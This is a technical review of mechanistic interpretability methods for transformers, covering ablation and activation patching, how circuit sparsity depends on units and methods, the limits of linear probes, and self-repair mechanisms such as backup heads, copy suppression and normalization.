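# How sparse learned behaviors are inside transformers, and what sparsity buys for removing them

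## Transformer components, ablation and what makes a behavior sparse

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes these scores, but engineers don't assign tasks to its parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which parts do what. They often report that a learned behavior, such as recalling a fact or refusing a harmful request, depends on a small share of the network, and they call such a behavior sparse. If they are right, disabling that share might remove the behavior and leave the rest of the model intact. The usefulness of such a report depends on what the researchers counted and how they disabled it.

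### Components and directions

Each token position in a transformer has a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and passes through a series of layers with two steps each. In the first step several attention heads work in parallel. Each head takes information from the streams at this and earlier positions and adds a vector to the stream at the current one. In the second step a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, takes the stream at a single position, computes a long list of intermediate numbers from it and adds a vector back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After the last layer it is a plain sum:

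z = e + Σₗ ( Σₕ aₗₕ + mₗ )

Here e is the embedding, aₗₕ is the output of head h in layer l, and mₗ is the output of the MLP in layer l. The model rescales z and multiplies it by a final matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues point out in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that the logits are linear in these outputs when the scaling factor is held constant, so each term of the sum contributes separately to each logit.

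An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the stream. Heads, neurons and whole layers are all components, meaning parts that researchers can disable individually. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, which are the values the network computes on a given input. It need not correspond to any single part of the network. For a direction d of length 1, the amount of it in a stream h is the dot product d·h.

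### Ablation and patching on a small example

Ablation means replacing a component's output and measuring how the model's answer changes. The variants are easiest to compare on a model small enough to work through by hand. The example model has a residual stream with two entries, and one attention head, A, followed by one neuron, N. The prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the contrasting prompt is "The Louvre is in". The score is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", which in this model equals the first entry of the final residual stream.

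Both prompts end in the same word, so the embedding at the last position is (0, 1) in each. Head A adds (4, 2) on the Colosseum prompt and (−4, 0) on the Louvre prompt. Neuron N takes the second entry of the stream, subtracts 1, sets any negative result to zero, and adds the result to the first entry. On the Colosseum prompt, the stream is (4, 3) after A, N adds 2, and the score is 6. On the Louvre prompt, the stream is (−4, 1) after A, N adds nothing, and the score is −4.

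Zero ablation replaces A's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set, here the two prompts. Resample ablation uses its value on another prompt. Directional ablation leaves every component in place and deletes one direction from the stream:

h′ = h − (d·h) d

With d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (4, 3), the dot product is 4.8 and the stream becomes (1.12, −0.84).

| Intervention on the Colosseum prompt | Output of A | Value of N | Score |
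|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| Zero ablation of A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation of A | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Resample ablation of A | (−4, 0) | 0 | −4 |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8) deleted after A | (4, 2) | 0 | 1.12 |

Replacing the head's output lowers the score by 6, 5 or 10 points, depending on the replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains the difference by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may carry false information or push later components into states that never occurred in training. The score of −4 is a case of spoofing, since the head's new output identifies the landmark as the Louvre.

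Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. They tested it on indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median head or MLP layer, the damage under optimal ablation was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of what the older methods measured in this task was therefore spoofing. Li and Janson also use a gentler form of directional ablation, which keeps the average amount of the direction d and removes only the deviation from the average activation μ along d, so that h′ = μ + (h − μ) − (d·(h − μ)) d.

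Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the prompts, while zero ablation also deletes whatever is constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. In the sentence about Mary and John, zero ablation can therefore identify the components that make the model predict a name. Mean ablation leaves the constant information in place, so it identifies the components that determine which name the model predicts.

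Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Noising copies a value from the corrupted prompt (here the Louvre) into the clean run, which is the same operation as resample ablation. Denoising copies a value from the clean run into the corrupted one. Copying A's Colosseum output into the Louvre run raises the score from −4 to 6, because N then also receives the clean value. Copying N's value alone raises it only to −2.

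Path patching limits the intervention to one route. Suppose A's Louvre output reaches the final stream but N still receives the Colosseum version. Then N stays at 2 and the score is −4 + 2 = −2. The drop from 6 to −2 is A's direct effect, measured with every other component held at its original value. The drop from 6 to −4 is its total effect, which includes the reactions of everything downstream. Of the 10 points, 8 are direct and 2 pass through N. In practice, the definition of a direct effect varies. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the heads behind indirect object identification, froze the other attention heads during path patching but let the MLPs recompute, so a "direct" effect there includes whatever passes through the MLPs. In real models, later components can also offset an ablation (self-repair), which makes the total effect smaller than the direct one.

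### Sufficient without being necessary

Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient, meaning that restoring its active value brings the behavior back. Noising and the other ablations test whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the behavior appears whenever at least one of them outputs 1. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run brings the behavior back, so A is sufficient. Ablating A alone in the clean run does not stop the behavior, because B still outputs 1, so A is not necessary. The same holds for B. If the behavior instead requires both heads, restoring A alone does not bring it back, but ablating A alone stops it, so A is necessary but not sufficient.

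A behavior is hard to remove when either of two heads, A or B, can produce it alone. Ablating the heads one at a time makes both look unimportant, because the remaining head still produces the behavior. Denoising can correctly identify A as sufficient, but deleting A will not stop the behavior. Denoising can also miss earlier components that a later one depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head and a later neuron. Restoring only the neuron's clean value restores the answer, because that value already reflects the head's output. A single sufficient neuron late in the network may therefore depend on many earlier components.

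Researchers call a set of components that together produce a behavior, usually with the connections (edges) between them, a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score a circuit C on both counts. If m is the output score,

faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

where m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(M) the score of the intact model and m(∅) the score with everything ablated. A sufficient circuit scores near 1. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit itself ablated and the rest left running, and there the ideal is 0. In the case where either head will do, the circuit consisting of A alone has a perfect faithfulness of 1 and the worst possible completeness, also 1. Many claims of sparsity rest on faithfulness, but a claim that ablation will stop the behavior needs completeness.

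### Sparse in which units

Calling a behavior "sparse" means little without specifying the unit being counted, such as neurons or directions. Suppose a behavior depends on one direction in an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, represented by a vector of length 1 whose entries are all 0.01. The behavior then depends on a single direction but on all 10,000 neurons, and both counts are correct.

MLP neurons are more natural units than entries of the residual stream because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so its individual entries have no special standing. Arora and colleagues compared circuits built from different units for subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The parents") in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of MLP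 neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of equal quality made of entries of the MLP's output vector, though both describe the same layers doing the same task. With a better method for ranking neurons, roughly 200 of them gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

A sparse autoencoder supplies yet another unit. It is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activation x as a combination of many learned directions dᵢ, with only a few in use at any one time:

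fᵢ = ReLU( wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ ),  x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and wᵢ, b and cᵢ are learned. Each i indexes a feature, and fᵢ is that feature's strength on this input. A behavior may depend on ten features even if each feature's direction involves every neuron in the layer. To ablate a feature, researchers subtract fᵢdᵢ from the activation. This is weaker than deleting the direction dᵢ, because other features whose directions overlap with dᵢ can leave some of it in the activation. The features only approximate the activation, so part of it belongs to no feature.

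The choice of unit affects whether an ablation can be selective. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models, first using heads and MLP layers as units and then using neurons. They took the top-ranked 10% of units on each example as that example's circuit, and the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits as the task's circuit. The circuits made of heads and layers were stable, with the task's circuit covering a median of 89% of a single example's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the other tasks' circuits. With neurons, this gap was 29 points, but the median coverage was only 4%. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, gave results similar to those for neurons.

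An MLP layer counts as one component, even though it contains thousands of neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers were about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. Finding that a task needs only a tenth of a model's components can therefore be of little use for removal, if every other task needs the same tenth.

Sparse use of components is also different from a sparse change to the weights, in which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) alters only a few matrix entries. Altering one matrix in an early layer can change the input to everything after it, so a behavior learned through a few weight changes may still use many components. Low-rank structure is a third property. A change to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has rank one if it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. Such a change may alter all million entries, but 2,000 numbers describe it and it can only push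 the output along a single direction. A change to the diagonal alone alters 0.1% of the entries and can have full rank. Every attention head is low-rank by design, whether or not any behavior depends on it. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head typically operates in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, within a residual stream that may have tens of thousands.

### How the count depends on the method

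To report that, say, 5% of a model's heads carry a behavior, researchers have to rank the heads, choose a cutoff, ablate the heads on one side of it, and compare the resulting damage with a baseline.

Ablating every component separately is slow, so most rankings use gradients to approximate the effect. Li and Subramani compared two such methods on the same tasks and models, and found that the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits from the two methods had a Jaccard overlap in heads and layers (members in both, divided by members in either) of 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks ranked by one of the methods had an overlap of 0.56.

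Researchers often choose the cut-off themselves. Li and Subramani tried keeping the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30% of units, and any of these could have been the reported share. Adding components until the circuit reproduces the behavior well enough does not always settle the matter, because error can also rise as components are added. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports one input on which the circuit's error was 0.267 with only 31 edges and rose to around 80 when the circuit grew.

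The type of ablation affects both how well a circuit scores and how large it appears to be. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation, including the unit, the replacement value and the token positions, and found that seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. They re-scored the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. When they ablated the edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Zero ablation tends to make a behavior look less sparse than mean ablation does. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), more components had to stay in the model to keep its performance under zero ablation.

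Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran the most thorough test of this kind, with 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges (0.03% to 31%), and both extremes were common. The pairing of ablation type and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in size. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. The test covers only one small model and one task, but the field has studied that task more closely than any other. A figure for the share of edges behind it would be close to meaningless without the settings.

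Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits looked different, but each also worked on the other prompts, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. Mahale tested whether the same explanation covered the GPT-2 circuits and found that it did not, because pairs of them agreed on which examples they got right hardly more often than chance. The two results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one discovery method throughout, and repeated runs of one method may produce interchangeable versions of a mechanism. Mahale varied the method, and changing the ablation can change what the circuit has to do.

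Many studies select particular edges but, when testing the circuit, keep every outgoing connection of the components involved. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that this inflated apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit with a higher faithfulness score is not necessarily better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and found cases where the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new prompts.

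Then there is the comparison. Ablating a tenth of any network will probably hurt it, so the damage from ablating a circuit means something only next to the damage from a random set. Li and Subramani drew their random sets from outside the circuit and matched them in size and in the mix of heads and MLP layers, then computed

necessity = ( accuracy with random set ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated ) / accuracy of intact model

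The result was clearly positive for most tasks but low for Boolean logic, even though the same components recurred across its examples. Matching the mix of heads and MLP layers matters because a random set of mostly single heads would be a weak comparison for a circuit with many MLP layers. Controls can also provide evidence for a circuit. At a fixed size, Mahale's circuits located the behavior in the network more consistently than random sets of edges did.

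### Why a probe does not show a cause

Looking for a behavior inside a model takes less compute with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the two-entry model above, the second entry of the final stream is 3 on the Colosseum prompt and 1 on the Louvre prompt, so a probe could tell the landmarks apart perfectly from that entry. Deleting the entry at that point doesn't change the score, which depends only on the first entry.

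A probe may even learn the task on its own. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which give words random labels to see how much a probe can memorize (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). Control tasks help guard against misleading probes, but they don't show whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires intervening on the model.

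In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also affect the model's answers, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They split the activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Ablating 16 of these shared features flipped the model's True/False answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for 16 random ones. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's output more than ablating the shared ones did. The flips were mostly from True to False and did not make the model more accurate, so ablating even the causal features did not make it more honest.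 The test covers one probe in one model, though *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar separation between decodability and causal effect in two smaller models.

Information that a probe can barely decode can still affect a model's output. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that influenced the answer although a probe could barely decode the count from them, and final-layer activations with the opposite pattern. A linear probe may also fail only because the information is encoded nonlinearly, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions. A probe that stops working after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablation removed the information.

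Disabling the components that seem to carry a behavior can result in suppression, rerouting or removal. Suppression means the behavior stops under the conditions tested, but the mechanism or information behind it remains in the model. Rerouting means the behavior continues, or later returns, through other components. Removal means the behavior stays absent on new inputs, under further interventions and after brief retraining.

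## How later layers compensate when a component is ablated

When a component is ablated, components in later layers often change their outputs in the same forward pass, with all weights fixed, and offset part of the damage. This self-repair can make an important component look dispensable, because an ablation shows how much a model needs a component only if the rest of the network works as before. It can also preserve a behavior after the components that normally produce it are removed. The first known case comes from indirect object identification, the name task in GPT-2 small.

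### Backup heads in the name task

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" is John, the name that occurs only once. On sentences like this, the model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56. *Interpretability in the Wild* traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that Mary has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Mary) carry this information to the last position, where it steers the name-mover heads away from Mary. The three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9), then attend to John and copy the name to the output.

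Mean-ablating all three name movers together lowered the logit difference by only 5%, even though they have the largest positive direct effects in the circuit. When the researchers repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads that now wrote the right name to the output. They called the eight strongest of these the backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the repeated name.

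A smaller circuit without the backup heads reproduced the intact model's logit difference about as well as the full circuit did, so testing faithfulness alone would not have revealed them. Even the full circuit was incomplete. A search for the most revealing ablations found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently, by up to 3.09 logits. This suggests that GPT-2 small has still more ways of producing the name. *Interpretability in the Wild* found the backups by ablating heads and then looking for others that compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) has since turned this approach into a systematic search.

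### Copy suppression

Two other heads in the circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the name movers. They attend to John and lower its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it does the same there. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

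Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7%, when the model is predicting a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. When McDougall and colleagues ablated everything the head does except this mechanism, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output.

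Copy suppression produces self-repair almost automatically, because ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of John, so the suppressors attend less to John and subtract less from its logit. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two suppressors accounted for 39% of the net change. They also compensate for each other. Once 10.7 has suppressed a prediction, 11.10 has less left to suppress, so ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress more.

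In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the suppressors attend more to John and the backup heads attend less. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to John and copy the name. McDougall and colleagues looked for the signal that triggers this by editing what the name movers pass to later heads. Deleting the direction that raises the logit for John barely affected most of the backup heads, so those heads must be responding to something else in the residual stream, which they did not identify.

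### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in a larger model than GPT-2 small and on a less narrow task than the name task. They tested factual recall in a Chinchilla-family model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn at the last token position, replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts. Their score was the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, relative to the average logit.

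For most prompts and layers, a layer's total effect on the score was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also disrupts later layers that use its output.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 began to contribute much more to the answer. Most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They then added up the changes in all later layers:

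compensation = Σ ( d′ₗ − dₗ )

Here dₗ is the direct effect of a later attention or MLP layer in the intact model, and d′ₗ is its direct effect after the ablation.

At middle layers, the compensation restored about 70% of the lost score. It was incomplete on average at every layer past layer 13, so ablating these layers still did some harm. The relation between the lost direct effect and the compensation was strongest at layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was across prompts, not how much of the score the model recovered. The relation was weak in early layers because they have almost no direct effect on the answer, even though ablating them does a lot of damage. The last layers have few or no later layers to compensate for them.

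### Takeover and weakened erasure

When attention layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the compensation came from late MLPs rather than from other attention layers. In the intact model, many of these MLPs lower the logit of the leading token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an ablation removes the attention output that promotes this token, the MLPs erase less. Attention layers accounted for considerably more of the response when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 22 the MLP response predicted the total better than the attention response did.

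Takeover and weakened erasure can produce the same amount of self-repair but leave the behavior in different states. Suppose an early component adds 1 logit to an answer. In a model with takeover, a later component adds nothing before the ablation and 0.7 logits after it. In a model with weakened erasure, a later component subtracts 0.7 logits before the ablation and nothing after it. The later component's contribution rises by 0.7 in both models, but after the ablation it adds 0.7 logits to the answer in the first model and none in the second.

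| | Takeover | Weakened erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Early component, intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Later component, intact model | 0 | −0.7 |
| Sum, intact model | 1 | 0.3 |
| Later component after the ablation | 0.7 | 0 |
| Sum after the ablation | 0.7 | 0 |
| Fall in the sum | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In both models, the answer loses 0.3 logits instead of the 1 expected from the direct effect. Takeover leaves most of the support for the answer, while weakened erasure leaves none, so a self-repair score of 70% doesn't show that 70% of a behavior survives. Takeover is the greater obstacle to removing a behavior because another component now produces it.

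### Self-repair of single heads

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and the name task and factual recall are both special cases. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on general training text, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. For each token they replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, recorded how the logit of the correct next token changed, and computed

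self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and the replacement contributes nothing, ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value for a helpful head means that later components performed worse without it and added to the damage.

Averaged over many tokens, the model partly compensated for ablating a good number of heads in later layers, but the amount of repair varied enormously. When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of several heads in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the same head was repaired well on one token and hardly at all on another. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For head 20.14, the direct effect on a token was almost no help in predicting the effect of ablation.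 Rushing and Nanda had suspected that ablating whole layers caused the noise in earlier work, but it persisted when they ablated single heads.

The MLP part of the response is sparse in that a single neuron can restore a noticeable share of the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head shortly before the last MLP layer and measured the change in each neuron of that layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Many of the top neurons had a negative effect on the answer in the intact model and a weaker negative effect after the ablation, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

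The neurons that do the repair differ from prompt to prompt. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each token, and no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists. Roughly 60% of the neurons in a layer hardly changed, and the small increases and decreases in the other 40% largely cancelled. So a few neurons can explain much of the repair on one prompt, but disabling a small fixed set of them would probably not prevent repair on the next.

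### Repair by normalization

Some self-repair involves no later head or neuron. Pythia models run the attention heads and the MLP of a layer in parallel, so nothing follows a head in the last layer except the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for last-layer heads too.

Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream z by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Let w be the vector that turns the normalized stream into the logit of the correct token. Then, leaving out constant terms,

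logit = (w·z) / S

An ablation changes the stream by some vector δ, and with it the factor from S to S′. Direct effects use the original factor, so the change in the head's direct effect is ΔDE = (w·δ)/S. The new logit is

logit′ = (w·(z + δ)) / S′ = (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE)

and subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) logit + (S/S′) ΔDE

If ablating a head shortens the residual stream, S/S′, the ratio of the stream's length before ablation to its length after, is greater than 1, and normalization enlarges whatever remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution leaves 14.5, which normalization scales up to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in length offsets 0.29, more than half of what the head contributed.

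Ablations usually shorten the residual stream. The output of a head that strongly predicts the right token tends to point in roughly the same direction as the other components' outputs, so removing it makes the sum smaller. For one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. Zero ablation shortened the stream on all of them, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect had been to increase it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor at its original value.

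The normalization factor is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so apart from the effect of the constant terms, it can't change which token ranks first. It can raise the probability that an ablated model assigns to its answer, but it can't restore the original answer if another token now ranks higher.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They computed the share separately for each of the tokens on which a head mattered most. They limited each share to between 0 and 100%, because extreme values would otherwise have made the average uninformative. The figure depends heavily on these choices, and they describe it as a rough indication. In places they call it a share of all self-repair, but they measured a share of the direct effect.

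Normalization played a much smaller role in other experiments. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. They attribute self-repair to components that already oppose the ablated ones in the intact model. They studied four instruction-tuned models judging whether statements were true. Instead of removing a neuron's output, they moved it towards its value on a matching statement of the opposite kind, which need not shorten the stream. The two percentages also have different denominators. Together, the results suggest that normalization repair depends strongly on the type of ablation, as expected from the equation.

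### How repair varies with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all these mechanisms in one experiment. They returned to the name task and set the outputs of the heads that retrieve the right name to zero. They then split the result exactly:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the logit difference at the output, and D is the direct contribution lost from the ablated heads. R is how much less the copy suppressors subtract, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalization. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, ablating ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. The other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32, and normalization supplied the rest.

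They also tested six Pythia models, which all learned from the same data in the same order. They adjusted the ablation so that each model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. These are the results for four of the sizes, in logits:

| Parameters | Contribution lost (D) | Weaker suppression (R) | Other heads | MLPs | Normalization (N) | Fall at output (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
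| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The smallest model repaired all of the damage, mostly through weaker suppression. The 1-billion-parameter model repaired more than it lost, and almost all of the repair came from other heads. In the 12-billion-parameter model, every mechanism contributed a little, and about two thirds of the loss reached the output. So models with the same architecture and training data can respond quite differently to the same kind of damage.

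Part of the reason is that large models have less suppression to release. Before ablation, the suppressors subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. But the largest model still had working backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues ablated its name-retrieving heads again while holding the backup heads at their original outputs, the fall at the output grew from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. That increase of 0.30 is far more than the net contribution of 0.07 from other heads would suggest. Gupta and colleagues think that some heads may respond helpfully and others harmfully, so that the changes cancel in the sum, but they have not tested this.

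The backup response was also less sparse in the largest model. One head provided at least 90% of the positive response at 1 billion parameters, but that share took 34 heads at 12 billion, so disabling the backups as well would mean finding far more heads in the larger model.

In this experiment, Gupta and colleagues withheld the output of the name-retrieving heads only from selected later heads. The suppressors reacted, but the backup heads hardly did. The backups did respond when the ablation affected the whole model, which suggests that the signal that activates them reaches them at least partly through other components. This fits the earlier finding in GPT-2 small that the backups don't depend much on the direction for the right name.

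Repair also declined with size in OPT, another family of models. When Gupta and colleagues damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits, the share of the loss on the name task that reached the output rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. But the trend may not hold in general. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair at middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, while the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model repaired only about a third of its loss. The studies differ in task, model family and the unit ablated, and any of these could matter more than size.

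### Why self-repair exists

It is puzzling that training produces spare attention heads, since a finished model never loses one in normal use. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, may strengthen self-repair in GPT-2 because it rewards a network for not relying on any one part. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that dropout was responsible for the spare heads, but self-repair doesn't require it. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied and the Pythia models also self-repair, and they were trained without dropout.

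McGrath and colleagues offer a variant of the same idea. Training updates might occasionally break a component by accident, and a network with backups would then lose less performance. They call this natural dropout and describe it as conjecture. Nobody seems to have tested it directly. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, provide some indirect evidence on whether a network must be damaged during training to tolerate damage later. They trained small attention-only transformers on intact number sequences and found that the models could often continue a sequence correctly after some of its entries had been corrupted. Some robustness can therefore arise without corrupted training examples. However, the damage was to the input, and components could still have failed by accident during training.

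Much of self-repair could also be a side effect of something useful. Normalization repair follows from arithmetic alone. Copy suppression plausibly helps the intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so. The head may therefore have developed to prevent confident mistakes, which training penalizes heavily, or to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. In either case, the model would use suppressors in normal operation, and self-repair would appear only when a researcher ablates the components they oppose.

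Gupta and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. In their four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name over the wrong one rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, as if later layers were correcting an overshoot. In the two largest models, which have little suppression, the preference peaks at the output. Overshoot and suppression also broadly rise and fall together within a model during training. This is only a correlation, and it depends on the score, since the overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of the wrong name.

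Some heads that did little before an ablation take over the removed component's work afterward, which neither normalization nor suppression explains. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) traces this takeover to the structure of language. Different parts of a text often carry evidence about the same hidden fact, such as its topic. If heads learn to use different pieces of that evidence, each can partly replace the others.

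They tested this by training identical small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequences. In one kind, a hidden variable influenced every segment of a sequence, so predicting certain tokens well required evidence from several segments. The other kind had matching surface statistics but no shared variable. When they ablated single heads, models trained on the first kind compensated, and the others showed close to zero compensation. When they ablated whole layers, the difference was weak and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In a larger experiment, a model trained on text from an artificial grammar showed more compensation than OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural language. A model trained on text with only short-range statistics showed none.

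This is the most direct test of a cause so far, because Rohweder and colleagues made compensation appear or disappear by changing the training data. Their mathematical argument shows that, under its assumptions, ablating one of two redundant parts does not lower the score for the right token on average, but real models usually recover only part of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda favor an explanation they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves an estimate of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads in different layers can do the same task, and the first to do it also writes a signal that the task is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task instead.

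Some of Rushing and Nanda's observations fit well with the idea that a head's output signals that its task is complete. Backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text, without any ablation, and they also do so when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of certain heads to the same heads' input, some of these heads contributed less. In the example they examined closely, the reduction grew with the amount added.

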